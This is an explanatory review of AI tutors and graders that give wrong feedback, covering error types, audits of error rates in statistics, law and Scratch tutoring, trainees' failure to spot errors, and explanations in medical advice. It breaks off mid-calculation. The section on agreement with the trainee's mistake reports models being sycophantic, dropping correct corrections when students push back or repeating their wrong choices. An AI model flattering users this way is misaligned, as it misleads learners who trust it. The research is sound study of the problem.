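# AI coaches that make mistakes: how wrong advice affects trainees, and how such systems are tested and supervised

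## What is an AI coach, and what counts as an error?

An AI coach is an artificial intelligence system that gives people feedback or advice to improve their own performance or learning. A trainee is anyone who learns or practises with the coach, including a school pupil, a surgical resident or a whole team in the middle of a job. Older tutoring programs chose their comments from a set that teachers had written in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write a new comment for every answer, so one lecturer can offer individual feedback to hundreds of students. Usually nobody reads these comments before the student does, though some are wrong and the trainee is often the person least able to tell.

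### Four examples

In January 2024, 70 students in a statistics course at the University of Munich took a mock exam on a platform with a tutoring chatbot. The platform sent each answer and the lecturers' model solution to the language model GPT-4, which wrote a comment back. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked all 2,389 comments and found at least one error in 6.99% of them.

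An automatic grader returns a mark, sometimes with reasons. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark the code that 570 students wrote in a computer vision exam. Such a grader acts as a coach when students get the mark back and use it to decide what to redo, but as an examiner when it only settles a final grade.

*The Virtual Operative Assistant* (Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2020) describes the surgical-simulator tutor in this group, a program with no language model for trainees who remove a simulated brain tumour in virtual reality. The simulator records every movement, and the program reduces the record to four numbers: the greatest force on one instrument, the rate of bleeding, the distance between the two instrument tips, and the acceleration of the tool in one hand. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds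 the results, classes the trainee as skilled or novice by the total, and shows which of the four to improve.

Finally, a team coach watches people work together and prompts them when their plans seem to diverge. *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for pairs working on a computer task.

### How a coach differs from a decision aid

An AI coach is judged by what a person can do later, without it. This separates it from a decision aid, such as software that points out suspicious shadows on X-rays, which succeeds if radiologists find more tumours while using it, even if they learn nothing. *Deliberate Practice and Motor Learning Principles* makes the same distinction for people who lift loads at work, between a device that teaches a better movement and one, such as a back-support belt or an exoskeleton, that assists the movement while the worker wears it.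 A team coach that gives prompts during a live task is a borderline case, because its users want the task to go well and may also want to work better together next time.

The distinction rests on an old finding in psychology. Performance is what a teacher can observe during practice, while learning is lasting change. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed evidence that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. Some ways of practising even improve one while harming the other.

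Three measurements distinguish the two. Assisted performance is how well a trainee does while the coach is available. A retention test, usually given a few hours or days after practice and without the coach, measures what the trainee has kept. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* explains that the delay gives the temporary effects of practice time to wear off. A transfer test, also without the coach, sets new tasks that require the same skill. Suppose two groups start out equally good and practise the same problems, one with a coach and one with a textbook. The scores below are invented averages out of 20.

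| Measurement | Coach group | Textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| During practice | 17 | 12 |
| Retention test, one week later, no help | 11 | 12 |
| Transfer test, new problems, no help | 7 | 9 |

The coach adds five points when judged as a decision aid, but as a coach it has lowered its trainees' scores by one point on the old problems and two on the new ones. No one could have predicted this loss from the first row.

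Much of the research covers only the first row of the table or the rows just after it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback*, pooled 11 studies of pupils and students learning sports skills and found a very large average gain, about 1.5 standard deviations, but none of the pooled outcomes came from a delayed retention test or a transfer test. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, similarly criticize reviews of research on chatbots in education for reporting better task scores as better learning. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some undergraduates use AI while they studied a topic and wrote an essay, then tested all the students unaided, immediately and again a week later. The AI group scored higher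 both times, though by less after a week. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

That fading can happen even when the AI makes no mistakes, because correct help can replace the trainee's own thinking. This harm calls for different remedies than wrong advice does.

### Kinds of error

A false acceptance occurs when the coach marks wrong work as right. The Virtual Operative Assistant classified 4 of 22 novices as skilled and none of the 28 skilled participants as novices. In conversation, a false acceptance can be implicit. The scoring guide of *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test for AI tutors, counts it as a failure if the tutor builds further reasoning on a student's mistake, or only asks the student to go through the steps again without pointing out the problem.

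A false rejection is the reverse error, in which the coach marks correct work as wrong. Ten of the Munich students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income was associated with 0.3021 euro more spending on holidays. GPT-4's feedback marked this as incorrect and gave the answer as 30 cents.

Many papers call these two errors false positives and false negatives, and which is worse depends on the use. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), false rejection is the harmful error because it takes away points the student has earned, while a false acceptance is "at worst, lenient". Students there check their own results, so they can complain if they lose points. In coaching, false acceptance may well be the worse error, because a trainee whose mistake is marked right leaves with the mistake confirmed and has no reason to look again, as a trainee whose right answer is marked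 wrong would. Designers often cannot reduce both errors at once. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a strict matching rule rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule cut the false rejections to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

An AI coach can also judge an answer correctly but explain it wrongly. In 14 comments on a chi-squared calculation, a measure of how strongly two categories go together, GPT-4 gave one valid formula but explained a different one. Herklotz and colleagues worry more about this type of error than about the rejected cents, because a beginner can often spot a mistake about units but has little defence against a fluent but wrong explanation of a concept.

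A wrong recommendation is an error about what the trainee should do next. A tutoring program makes this error if it underrates a pupil and sets weeks of remedial exercises, even if the exercises themselves contain no mistakes. Correct advice can also be an error if it comes at the wrong time. A prompt can arrive after the team has already moved, and a hint on the first attempt can give away an answer that the student was about to find.

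An error is harder to notice when the coach gives feedback on the wrong goal, because every measurement may be accurate. In *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023) found that medical students who practised with an AI-based surgical curriculum damaged less healthy tissue but became less efficient at removing the tumour.

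### Random and systematic errors

If the same language model marks the same essay many times, its marks will vary. The error in a single run is *b* + *u*, where *b* is the average error over all runs and *u* is the fluctuation around it. The average, *b*, is the systematic error, which the coach repeats on the same kind of case. Averaging *n* independent runs divides the typical size of the fluctuation by √*n* but does not change *b*.

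A trainee who works with a coach for weeks also roughly averages its comments. Suppose a coach is wrong in 7% of its comments, at random. The chance that five comments in a row on the same point are all wrong is 0.07 to the fifth power, less than two in a million, so the correct comments soon outnumber the wrong ones. If the coach instead errs every time on that kind of case, all five comments are wrong and consistent with each other. People learn true rules from consistent feedback, and the trainee has no inner signal that this rule is false. Some people keep making a machine's systematic error after they stop using the machine, an effect researchers call bias transmission.

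Systematic errors can lean in one direction across a class. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), one model graded lower than the teaching assistants 5.6 times as often as it graded higher. Systematic errors can also affect one group of trainees more than others. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) gave three models matched pairs of answers that differed in phrasing. The worst model wrongly rejected correct answers 5 percentage points more often when the phrasing resembled a second-language speaker's. The researchers then simulated a tutor that picks exercises by estimated ability. A false rejection lowers the estimate, the tutor sets easier work, the pupil succeeds at it, and the low estimate appears correct. Their mathematical model predicts that the learner's ability declines when the rate of false rejection is high enough. The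 learners were simulated, and nobody has yet shown this cycle in real pupils.

One sentence from an instructor can cause such an error. When Habibullah and colleagues told AI graders to be harsh, award the minimum defensible score and never give partial credit for code that did not run, the marks from 14 of 17 openly downloadable models moved far from the human marks, and three of them no longer gave useful grades.

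### The path of an error

An error reaches a trainee in five steps. First, the coach takes in the task and what the trainee did. Next, it infers what the trainee meant or which situation this is. It then assesses the work against some standard. After that, it gives a comment, mark or prompt, or gives no response. Finally, the trainee accepts or rejects the advice.

The most frequent error in the Munich exam shows how a mistake in an early step can lead to a wrong judgment. One exercise asked for quartiles, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the data lie. The question just before it had introduced a new table, but in 34 comments, almost half of those on this exercise, GPT-4 used the old one. Either the new table was missing from the model's input, which is a failure of sensing, or the model had the new table but inferred that the question was about the old one. As a result,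 it assigned the quartiles from the wrong data, even though the lecturers had supplied the correct answers. A test of whether GPT-4 understands quartiles might not have revealed this problem.

The platform's standing instructions for the speaking step asked for positive, motivating language. They did not ask the model to express uncertainty, which *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) lists among the things a good AI teaching assistant should do. So the student received a confident comment about the wrong table. A student who remembered the new table could reject the comment, but one who was less sure might replace a correct reading with a wrong one. Asking a neighbour might not help, because the neighbour might have received the same comment. Herklotz and colleagues counted errors in the comments but did not track what students did with them, so how students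 responded in this case is a guess.

Psychologists have studied that last step as automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong suggestion when one's own judgement or other evidence would have been right. The idea comes from aviation research. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Automation bias also includes failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls an omission error. A false acceptance encourages this kind of error. A complete beginner who follows wrong advice may not, strictly speaking,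 be showing automation bias, because they have no better judgement to override. Telling beginners to trust themselves more will not help, because their problem is a lack of knowledge.

### Why zero errors is the wrong standard

Assurance means the tests, reviews and monitoring that give grounds for believing a system is safe enough for a stated use. "Safe enough" cannot mean free of error, because no human teacher meets that standard and a coach could meet it by never commenting on anything difficult.

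In a study by Habibullah and colleagues, the two people who marked each computer vision exam differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. The best AI grader differed from the average of their two marks by 1.64 points. This comparison favors the AI because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their noise, but after correcting for that, the researchers still found the model about half a point better than a human grader. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), raters scored written feedback on programming answers out of 10 without knowing its source. Nine teaching assistants had average scores between 5.97 and 9.63. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, averaged 8.50, and only two of the teaching assistants scored higher.

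A fair comparison sets the AI coach against whatever feedback trainees would otherwise have had. Herklotz and colleagues point out that in a course of 300, students often get no individual feedback, though they still want a higher standard for a machine when no teacher is there to step in. The comparison should cover the pattern of errors as well as the rate, because a single AI coach can repeat one mistake to every student in the course, whereas nine teaching assistants have different blind spots. It should also end by testing what trainees can do, which ratings of feedback quality don't measure. The McGill University group that built the Virtual Operative Assistant came close to this design in a trial outlined in *Selected abstracts from the 2021 simulation summit* (2021). Medical students got feedback from the program, feedback from a remote human expert, or no feedback over five practice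 operations, and then all of them attempted a more complex and realistic one.

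## How often are AI coaches wrong, and in what ways?

Most published error rates for AI coaches come from audits, in which people read what a coach told its trainees and count the mistakes. The rates range from about 2% to more than 60%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

### Two early audits

In 2023, law students at the University of Wollongong in Australia practised criminal law with SmartTest, a chatbot built on GPT-4 that used questions and model answers lecturers had supplied. Its developers, Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane, describe the trial in the university's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. About 35 students took part in each of five rounds. In three rounds, they worked through short scenarios, deciding for instance whether the accused had committed theft, and between 40% and 54% of conversations contained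 at least one piece of wrong or misleading feedback. In two later rounds with simple factual questions, such as the maximum sentencing discount for a guilty plea, the rate fell to between 6% and 27%. Even in those rounds, SmartTest sometimes affirmed a wrong answer before giving the right one.

The developers later replayed some of the failures with newer models, including GPT-4.5, and found no consistent improvement. This is weak evidence about newer models in general, because the developers replayed only cases that SmartTest had already got wrong.

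GPT-4's results on the Munich statistics exam look far better, with errors in 7% of its comments. One of the researchers, who also marks the real exam, read every comment, and a colleague checked the ones marked as faulty. They counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student, even a mistranslated word. Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 were on wrong answers. GPT-4 made errors in 11% of its comments on wrong answers and under 3% of those on right ones, so the errors mostly affected students who needed the help. The number of errors also varied by task, with none in 13 of the 38 tasks and more than 30 in each of two others. In one of those two, GPT-4 treated a yes-or-no variable, whether a household has children, as the number of children.

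Herklotz and colleagues divide the errors by how easily a student could spot them. The easy ones include the rejected cents, mistranslations, and invented details, such as birds and fish in a comment on dog and cat owners. These errors waste time, but a student who works out what went wrong may learn from them. The errors that are harder to spot are convincing but wrong explanations, including eight comments that confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories have none. The researchers sorted the errors by imagining themselves in the student's position, and did not test which ones students noticed. In the course survey, 93% of respondents rated the comments useful, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have revealed the problem.

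### From answers to sessions

The law audit counted conversations and the statistics audit counted comments, a difference that can greatly change the reported error rate. Suppose a coach is wrong in 2% of its answers and a trainee gets 20 answers in a session. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98 to the twentieth power, or about 0.67, so about 33% of sessions contain at least one error. An auditor could truthfully report an error rate of 2% per answer or 33% per session for the same coach.

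Real errors are rarely independent. If a coach gets 2% of its answers wrong, a 20-answer session contains 0.4 errors on average, whether or not the errors cluster. If no session ever had more than one error, 40% of sessions would contain one. If the errors came in whole sessions, say because the coach had loaded the wrong worksheet, only 2% of sessions would be affected, but every answer in them would be wrong.

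The average Munich student received 34 comments, 2.4 of them faulty. If errors were independent, about nine in ten students would have received at least one faulty comment. The statistics tutor may therefore have done worse per student than SmartTest, although its students sat a whole mock exam, while the law students chatted for ten minutes at most.

### Audits from 2026

The best recent result comes from *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 marked the handwritten mid-term papers of 60 computer graphics students in Saudi Arabia, who wrote in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, checked 20 of the papers and found the AI's feedback accurate for 92.8% of the items on which students lost marks and 97.8% of those with full marks. As in Munich, errors were more common where the student had gone wrong.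 The model's marks were also too high by an average of 0.68 out of 20. One recurring error was a false acceptance, in which the model gave credit for a keyword when the student had shown no grasp of the concept. The model had the most difficulty with hand-drawn answers.

AI graders do not always mark generously. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave laboratory reports an average of 7.91, compared with 8.63 from the instructors.

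A live conversation is harder to get right than a finished exam paper. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, recorded 23 German children aged 9 to 13 as they built programs in Scratch, a language of coloured blocks, while talking to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as a tutor. Gemini received the child's voice and a video feed of the screen. Of its 1,170 replies about the tasks, 17.0% contained a central factual error. Another 19.1% were imprecise or misleading because they left something out, and counting these as errors too would raise the rate to 36%.

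Other audits cover chatbots that teachers set up by writing instructions in plain language. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, collected 900 conversations between 35 such chatbots and their intended users, mostly university students. A language model, which the researchers had calibrated against human judgements, flagged incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. In 53.8%, it flagged that the chatbot had skipped a step the teacher's instructions required, a failure that an audit of factual accuracy alone would miss.

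| Audit | Model and date | Material checked | Judge | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Wollongong | GPT-4, 2023 | Law conversations, about 35 students per round | The developers | 40–54% of conversations on scenarios, 6–27% on simple questions |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4, January 2024 | 2,389 comments on statistics answers | Two of the researchers | 7.0% of comments |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, December 2025 | 1,170 spoken replies on Scratch tasks | Mainly the children's teacher | 17.0% of replies |
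| AlGhamdi | Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | Feedback on 20 handwritten exams | The course lecturer | 7.2% of items with lost marks, 2.2% with full marks |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly Claude models, February 2025 to July 2026 | 900 conversations on many subjects | A calibrated language model | 10.1% of conversations |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the models or to tell whether coaches have improved since 2023, because no two rows have the same task, unit and definition of error. To measure improvement, someone would have to give the same trainee answers to an old and a new model and have the same judges mark both models' responses. All of the models in the table now have newer successors.

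### Mistakes the coach misses

An AI coach can fail a trainee by overlooking a mistake, even if everything it says is true. In the Scratch lessons, the tutor gave 603 replies while the child's program contained a mistake, and it missed the mistake in 371 of them (61.5%). Often it talked about something else. Sometimes it confirmed the mistake, as when a child answered "yes" to a question about nesting two blocks and the tutor praised a nesting that was not on the screen. The 371 misses are not all separate mistakes, because one uncorrected mistake could count again at every turn. Still, the tutor missed mistakes in every session but one, and in that one it reported 11 mistakes that did not exist.

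In a pilot before the lessons, the tutor missed only 8 of 51 planted errors, a miss rate one quarter of the rate in the lessons. An adult had made one typical error at a time, described it clearly and spoken into a studio microphone in a quiet room. In the lessons, the children typically spoke six words at a time, interrupted the tutor and talked to each other. Google had also replaced the model with a newer version between the pilot and the lessons. Jacobs and colleagues cannot tell which of these differences mattered.

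Written feedback shows a similar gap. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared comments by university instructors and language models on the same kind of work. On answers that human graders had scored from 0 to 2, the instructors pointed out a misconception in 31.5% of their comments and the models in 5 to 7%. The models mostly listed missing content and included praise about twice as often as the instructors did.

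Misconceptions are especially hard to detect when the pupil's answer is correct. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, but the method fails on almost any other fraction. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, tested models on real pupils' answers of this type from the mathematics platform Eedi. A frontier language model detected 84% of the misconceptions, compared with 57% for an older, smaller model, but the best model raised about four false alarms for every genuine detection.

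Such a ratio can arise even when false alarms are uncommon. Suppose 20 of 1,000 correct answers rest on bad reasoning. A model that catches 84% of them finds 17. If it also wrongly flags 7% of the other 980, it adds 69 false alarms, and a teacher has to read 86 answers to find the 17. A coach that acted on every flag without a teacher's review would wrongly challenge about four pupils for each one whose reasoning was bad.

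### Agreement with the trainee's mistake

Language models tend to agree with their users even when this makes their answers less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic coach has no single error rate, because its accuracy depends partly on what the trainee already believes.

Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, tested how a student's stated opinion affects a model's accuracy by giving five OpenAI models 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint of that opinion. When the student asked whether a particular wrong option was the answer, accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Naming the right option raised it by about as much. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, was therefore up to 30 points more accurate for a student who was already right than for one who was wrong, while the gap for GPT-4o was about 8 points. Arvin asked for a single letter in reply, so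 the models could not reason in writing, and all five are now old. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, found that the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes dropped a correction when a scripted student cited class notes or used impressive jargon.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied the same problem in real conversations. They gave 60 adults with little chatbot experience four tasks about surviving an imagined emergency. In each task, participants ranked items on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. The researchers scored the top six items from 0 to 1 against an expert ranking that GPT-4o did not have, giving more weight to the highest places.

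People who started with worse rankings got worse advice. Their first attempts included an average of 2.2 items that the experts had not chosen, and GPT-4o's recommendations tended to include about one more such item for every four in the first attempt. When the advice repeated all of a person's wrong items instead of none, its predicted score was 0.39 lower and the person's final score was 0.09 lower. This smaller drop suggests that people did not simply copy the advice.

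Some of this link may have nothing to do with agreement, although the result for the trainee is the same whatever the cause. GPT-4o may tend to choose the same tempting items as people do, and those items would then appear in both lists even if the model had never seen the person's ranking. Arvin's experiment rules out this explanation for multiple-choice questions, because the questions stayed the same and only the hint changed. Koyuturk and colleagues add that a model may repeat items merely because they are already in the conversation, without any tendency to please the user.

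Between the second and third tasks, everyone watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. Then 28 people learned five general rules for writing clear requests, while the other 32 learned five rules for reducing sycophancy, such as leaving out their own assumptions and asking for criticism. The sycophancy training did not reduce the share of people's wrong items that GPT-4o repeated in its advice. It did cut the odds that GPT-4o would give a wrong item the same rank as the person had, by about three quarters relative to the general training. Part of that drop may be regression to the mean, since the group with sycophancy training had started with closer agreement on a related measure. Final rankings did not detectably improve. Because both groups saw the video, the comparison doesn't measure the warning's effect.

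### Exercise plans and CPR

Outside the classroom, advice often can't be checked against a known correct answer. Havers, Jelonnek and colleagues (2025), in *A professional assessment of training plans for muscle hypertrophy and maximal strength*, asked GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini in April 2024 for 16-week programmes for a fictional 25-year-old woman with six years of strength training. Ten experienced coaches rated the six plans from 1 to 5 on 27 criteria, including health screening, rest periods and how quickly loads increase, and judged them moderate in quality overall. But the coaches agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, scoring between −0.05 and 0.00 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The average rating is therefore little evidence of whether a plan is good, and it is not an error rate. Finding out whether the plans work or cause injuries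 would require a trial in which people follow them.

Physical coaching can also go wrong because of a misleading sensor reading. Some devices coach cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), in which a rescuer pushes on the chest of a person whose heart has stopped. An accelerometer on the chest tracks how far it moves down. *Compression feedback devices over estimate chest compression depth* (Perkins, Kocierz and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of such a device on a manikin with its own internal depth sensors. On a bed, the mattress accounted for 35 to 40% of the measured movement. Rescuers who followed the feedback compressed the chest by only 26 mm on a foam mattress and 32 mm on an inflatable one, while the international resuscitation committee, ILCOR (2024), recommends 50 to 60 mm. These devices are much simpler than a chatbot, but any coach that relies on a sensor could fail in the same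 way.

The measuring fault leads to wrong advice. Suppose the rescuer's hands move down 50 mm, but 37% of that is the mattress compressing.

1. The accelerometer correctly registers 50 mm of movement.
2. The device treats all of it as chest compression, though the chest has given way by only 31.5 mm and the mattress by 18.5 mm.
3. It compares 50 mm with the target and signals that the depth is good.
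4. The rescuer keeps pushing in the same way, and every later compression is too shallow by the same amount.

On this mattress, the rescuer's hands would have to travel 79 mm to compress the chest by 50 mm. The device would signal that these compressions were too deep, and a rescuer who followed its feedback would go back to pushing too shallowly. Because the error is systematic, more practice on the bed would only reinforce the shallow compressions.

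In the experiment by Perkins and colleagues, a board under the patient helped little, adding 2 to 3 mm. Subtracting a fixed amount would not solve the problem either, because the mattress's share varies with the patient's weight, the type of mattress and the depth of the push, as *A Feasibility Study for Measuring Accurate Chest Compression Depth and Rate* explains. That study tested a device with two accelerometers, which can separate the chest's movement from the bed's. Even so, a systematic review, *The use of CPR feedback/prompt devices during training* (2009), found good evidence that single-sensor devices help people acquire and retain CPR skills, and recommended calibrating them for the surface under the patient.

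## Do trainees notice wrong advice, and do explanations help?

The harm from a coach's errors depends on whether trainees act on them. To measure this, researchers deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, into a coach's advice. Because they know which answers are wrong, they can count how many of the errors people catch.

### A statistics chatbot with planned mistakes

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site resembling the online course platform Coursera and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. A comparison group encountered no errors.

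Participants could easily check the chatbot's answers because they had an online textbook and could search the web as they worked. Every answer had a button under it for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Even so, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university, Stevens Institute of Technology. Participants who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right on average, while the comparison group got 60 to 66% right on the same problems.

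How people checked the chatbot's answers partly explains this. Some compared an answer with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted. An expert can rely on this, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with a wrong answer, or may already share the misconception. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Those who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. Beginners could tell little from its tone, since most public chatbots sound confident by default even when they make things up, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

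Non-native English speakers and people with less experience of chatbots were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. Practice scores fell most among women and people who knew less statistics beforehand. Li suggests that instructors might keep such a chatbot out of the first lessons on a topic and introduce it for revision, when students know enough to question it.

These practice scores measure how well people did with assistance, not how much they learned. The gap of 30 points or more shows that the wrong advice badly damaged people's work on those problems. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that not every comparison relied on random assignment, so Li and colleagues adjusted statistically for other differences between learners. They found that undetected errors also harmed self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability to succeed.

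### Why a false acceptance is harder to catch

The chatbot answered questions, but many AI coaches judge work the trainee has already done. The trainee then has a reason to check an answer only if the coach marks it wrong.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, compared false acceptances and false rejections in a beginners' programming course at the University of Illinois. Students had to explain in plain English what a short piece of Python code does, and an automatic grader marked each explanation right or wrong. The grader was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. Students also saw model answers whatever their mark, so even those whose wrong answers the grader accepted could have found their mistakes by reading them.

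The researchers analysed the work of 29 students interviewed during the exercise and 36 who completed it alone as an online survey. Each student first did a set of practice problems with feedback. To produce enough errors, the researchers had the system mark two of the problems right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. The students then answered, without feedback, slightly changed versions of the problems, such as one with a "less than" sign changed to "greater than". The table gives the predicted chance of success on the changed version, statistically adjusted for the student, the problem and other differences.

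| Student's first answer | Mark it received | Later success, interview | Later success, survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| Wrong | Right (false acceptance) | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| Right | Right | 67.1% | 67.0% |
| Right | Wrong (false rejection) | 61.7% | 36.3% |

A false acceptance lowered later success in both settings. One reason is that students spent less time on the feedback when told they were right. In the survey, they spent about 3.4 seconds on it, compared with 4.8 seconds when the grader correctly marked the answer wrong. But even among students who spent equally long on the feedback, those whose wrong answers had been accepted were less likely to admit the mistake. Some interviewees read a model answer that contradicted their own and called the two similar. About three quarters of students agreed when the grader correctly marked their answer wrong, but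 only 37% of interviewees and 20% of survey participants recognized the mistake when it marked a wrong answer right. Of the 91 wrong answers students later gave to the changed problems after a false acceptance, 55 repeated the original mistake or added new ones.

More people probably notice errors than report them. In the survey, 17 of the 36 students admitted not reporting every grading error they spotted, so Li and colleagues left them out when estimating recognition. The 15% reporting rate for the statistics chatbot may likewise understate how many learners noticed its errors. But those learners' practice scores fell too far for most of them to have silently rejected the wrong advice and looked up the right answer.

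Survey participants spent more than twice as long on the feedback when the grader rejected a right answer as when it accepted one. This extra attention did not always protect them. The interviews showed no significant harm from false rejections, but in the survey the chance of later success fell by about 31 points, more than after a false acceptance, though that estimate rests on only 19 cases. The type of harm also differed. Across both settings, 23 later answers were wrong after a false rejection, and in 22 of them the student still understood the code but had described it badly. One student decided after a false rejection that the phrase "from list x" was unnecessary and left it out next time, but the course required that detail, so the later answer was wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that interviewees avoided this harm because they had to explain their thinking aloud.

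Stronger students were not better protected against false acceptances. In the survey, a false acceptance cut the later success rate of students who expected an A from 45% to 19%, and that of the other students from 24% to 11%. Both rates fell by more than half, so the stronger students may have lost more percentage points mainly because they started from a higher rate. They also recognized fewer false acceptances (18% against 28%), perhaps because they were more confident in their wrong answers. In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, people with less prior knowledge suffered most. The results may differ because knowledge helps people question an answer they asked for, while confidence makes them less likely to question a mark that confirms their own answer.

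Younger pupils doing longer work also seldom acted on false acceptances. Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, studied eighth-graders in the United States who wrote essays on the physics of a simulated roller coaster. A program checked each essay for six scientific ideas, and the pupils then revised their work. In a sample of 60 pupils, the program made 91 errors in 360 judgements, about 25%. In 67 of the errors, it credited a pupil with an idea that was not in the essay, and pupils revised that idea in only 15 cases (22%). When it wrongly reported an idea as missing, they revised it in 22 of 24 cases (92%).

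This comparison mixes ideas that were really missing, which need work, with ideas that were already there, which may not. A fairer comparison uses only the missing ideas. The study's counts imply that the program correctly pointed out 81 of these and that pupils worked on about 58 of them, or 72%. When the program overlooked a missing idea, pupils worked on it only 22% of the time, even though they knew the program could be wrong and a column in the feedback showed how accurate each judgement was likely to be. Dey and colleagues found no significant link between ignoring these errors and scores on a later physics test, but only 34 pupils had the data for that analysis, too few to rule out a link.

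### Students watch for the wrong error

Students who suspect a grader of making mistakes often suspect the wrong kind. In *Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) asked 70 students about an earlier version of the Illinois grader, which was about 90% accurate. It rejected 10% of right answers and accepted 15% of wrong ones. On average, the students thought it rejected 48% of right answers and accepted 17% of wrong ones. The second estimate looks accurate, but 19 of 22 interviewees said they had never considered that the grader might accept a wrong answer until the interviewers told them it did.

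A student looking at a mark needs to know how likely that particular mark is to be correct. This depends on the grader's two error rates and on how many answers are right to begin with. The published figures fit a course in which about 34% of answers are right. For every 1,000 answers:

1. The grader accepts 306 of the 340 right answers and rejects 34.
2. It rejects 561 of the 660 wrong answers and accepts 99.
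3. It therefore marks 405 answers right, and 99 of these marks (24%) are mistakes.
4. It marks 595 answers wrong, and 34 of these marks (6%) are mistakes.

Students put more trust in the less reliable mark. On average, they estimated that the mark "right" was correct 85% of the time and the mark "wrong" 55% of the time, while the actual figures were 76% and 94%.

Their experience gave them little chance to correct this. Several interviewees based their estimates on right answers they believed the grader had rejected, or on complaints from classmates, and students have little reason to complain when a wrong answer is marked correct. The instructor had also made the grader lenient because false rejections seemed more harmful to the course. That is defensible for an exam, but in homework it means more wrong answers are marked correct, which is the error students tend to overlook.

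### What an explanation adds

A mark without an explanation gives a trainee little to check. An explanation might help the trainee notice wrong advice, because it contains reasoning they can compare with the facts, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers show participants a case, give them an AI's advice and record how they answer.

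Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student chose treatments for 15 patients (3,855 decisions in total). One patient was a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack and needed a drug to lower the fats in his blood. The student divided 100 percentage points among five possible medicines, saw advice from GPT-4o, then divided the points again. Half of the students saw only the advice, and half also saw GPT-4o's reasons for it. Students earned more for putting more points on the right medicine, and the study measured accuracy as the average share of points they put on it.

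GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases. When it was right, explanations raised the students' accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 points. When it was wrong, explanations lowered their accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 points. Weighting each effect by how often it occurred gives the net gain:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points.

The same figures give a break-even accuracy, *p*, at which the gains and losses from explanations cancel out:

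*p* × 6.3 = (1 − *p*) × 4.9, so *p* = 4.9 / 11.2 ≈ 0.44.

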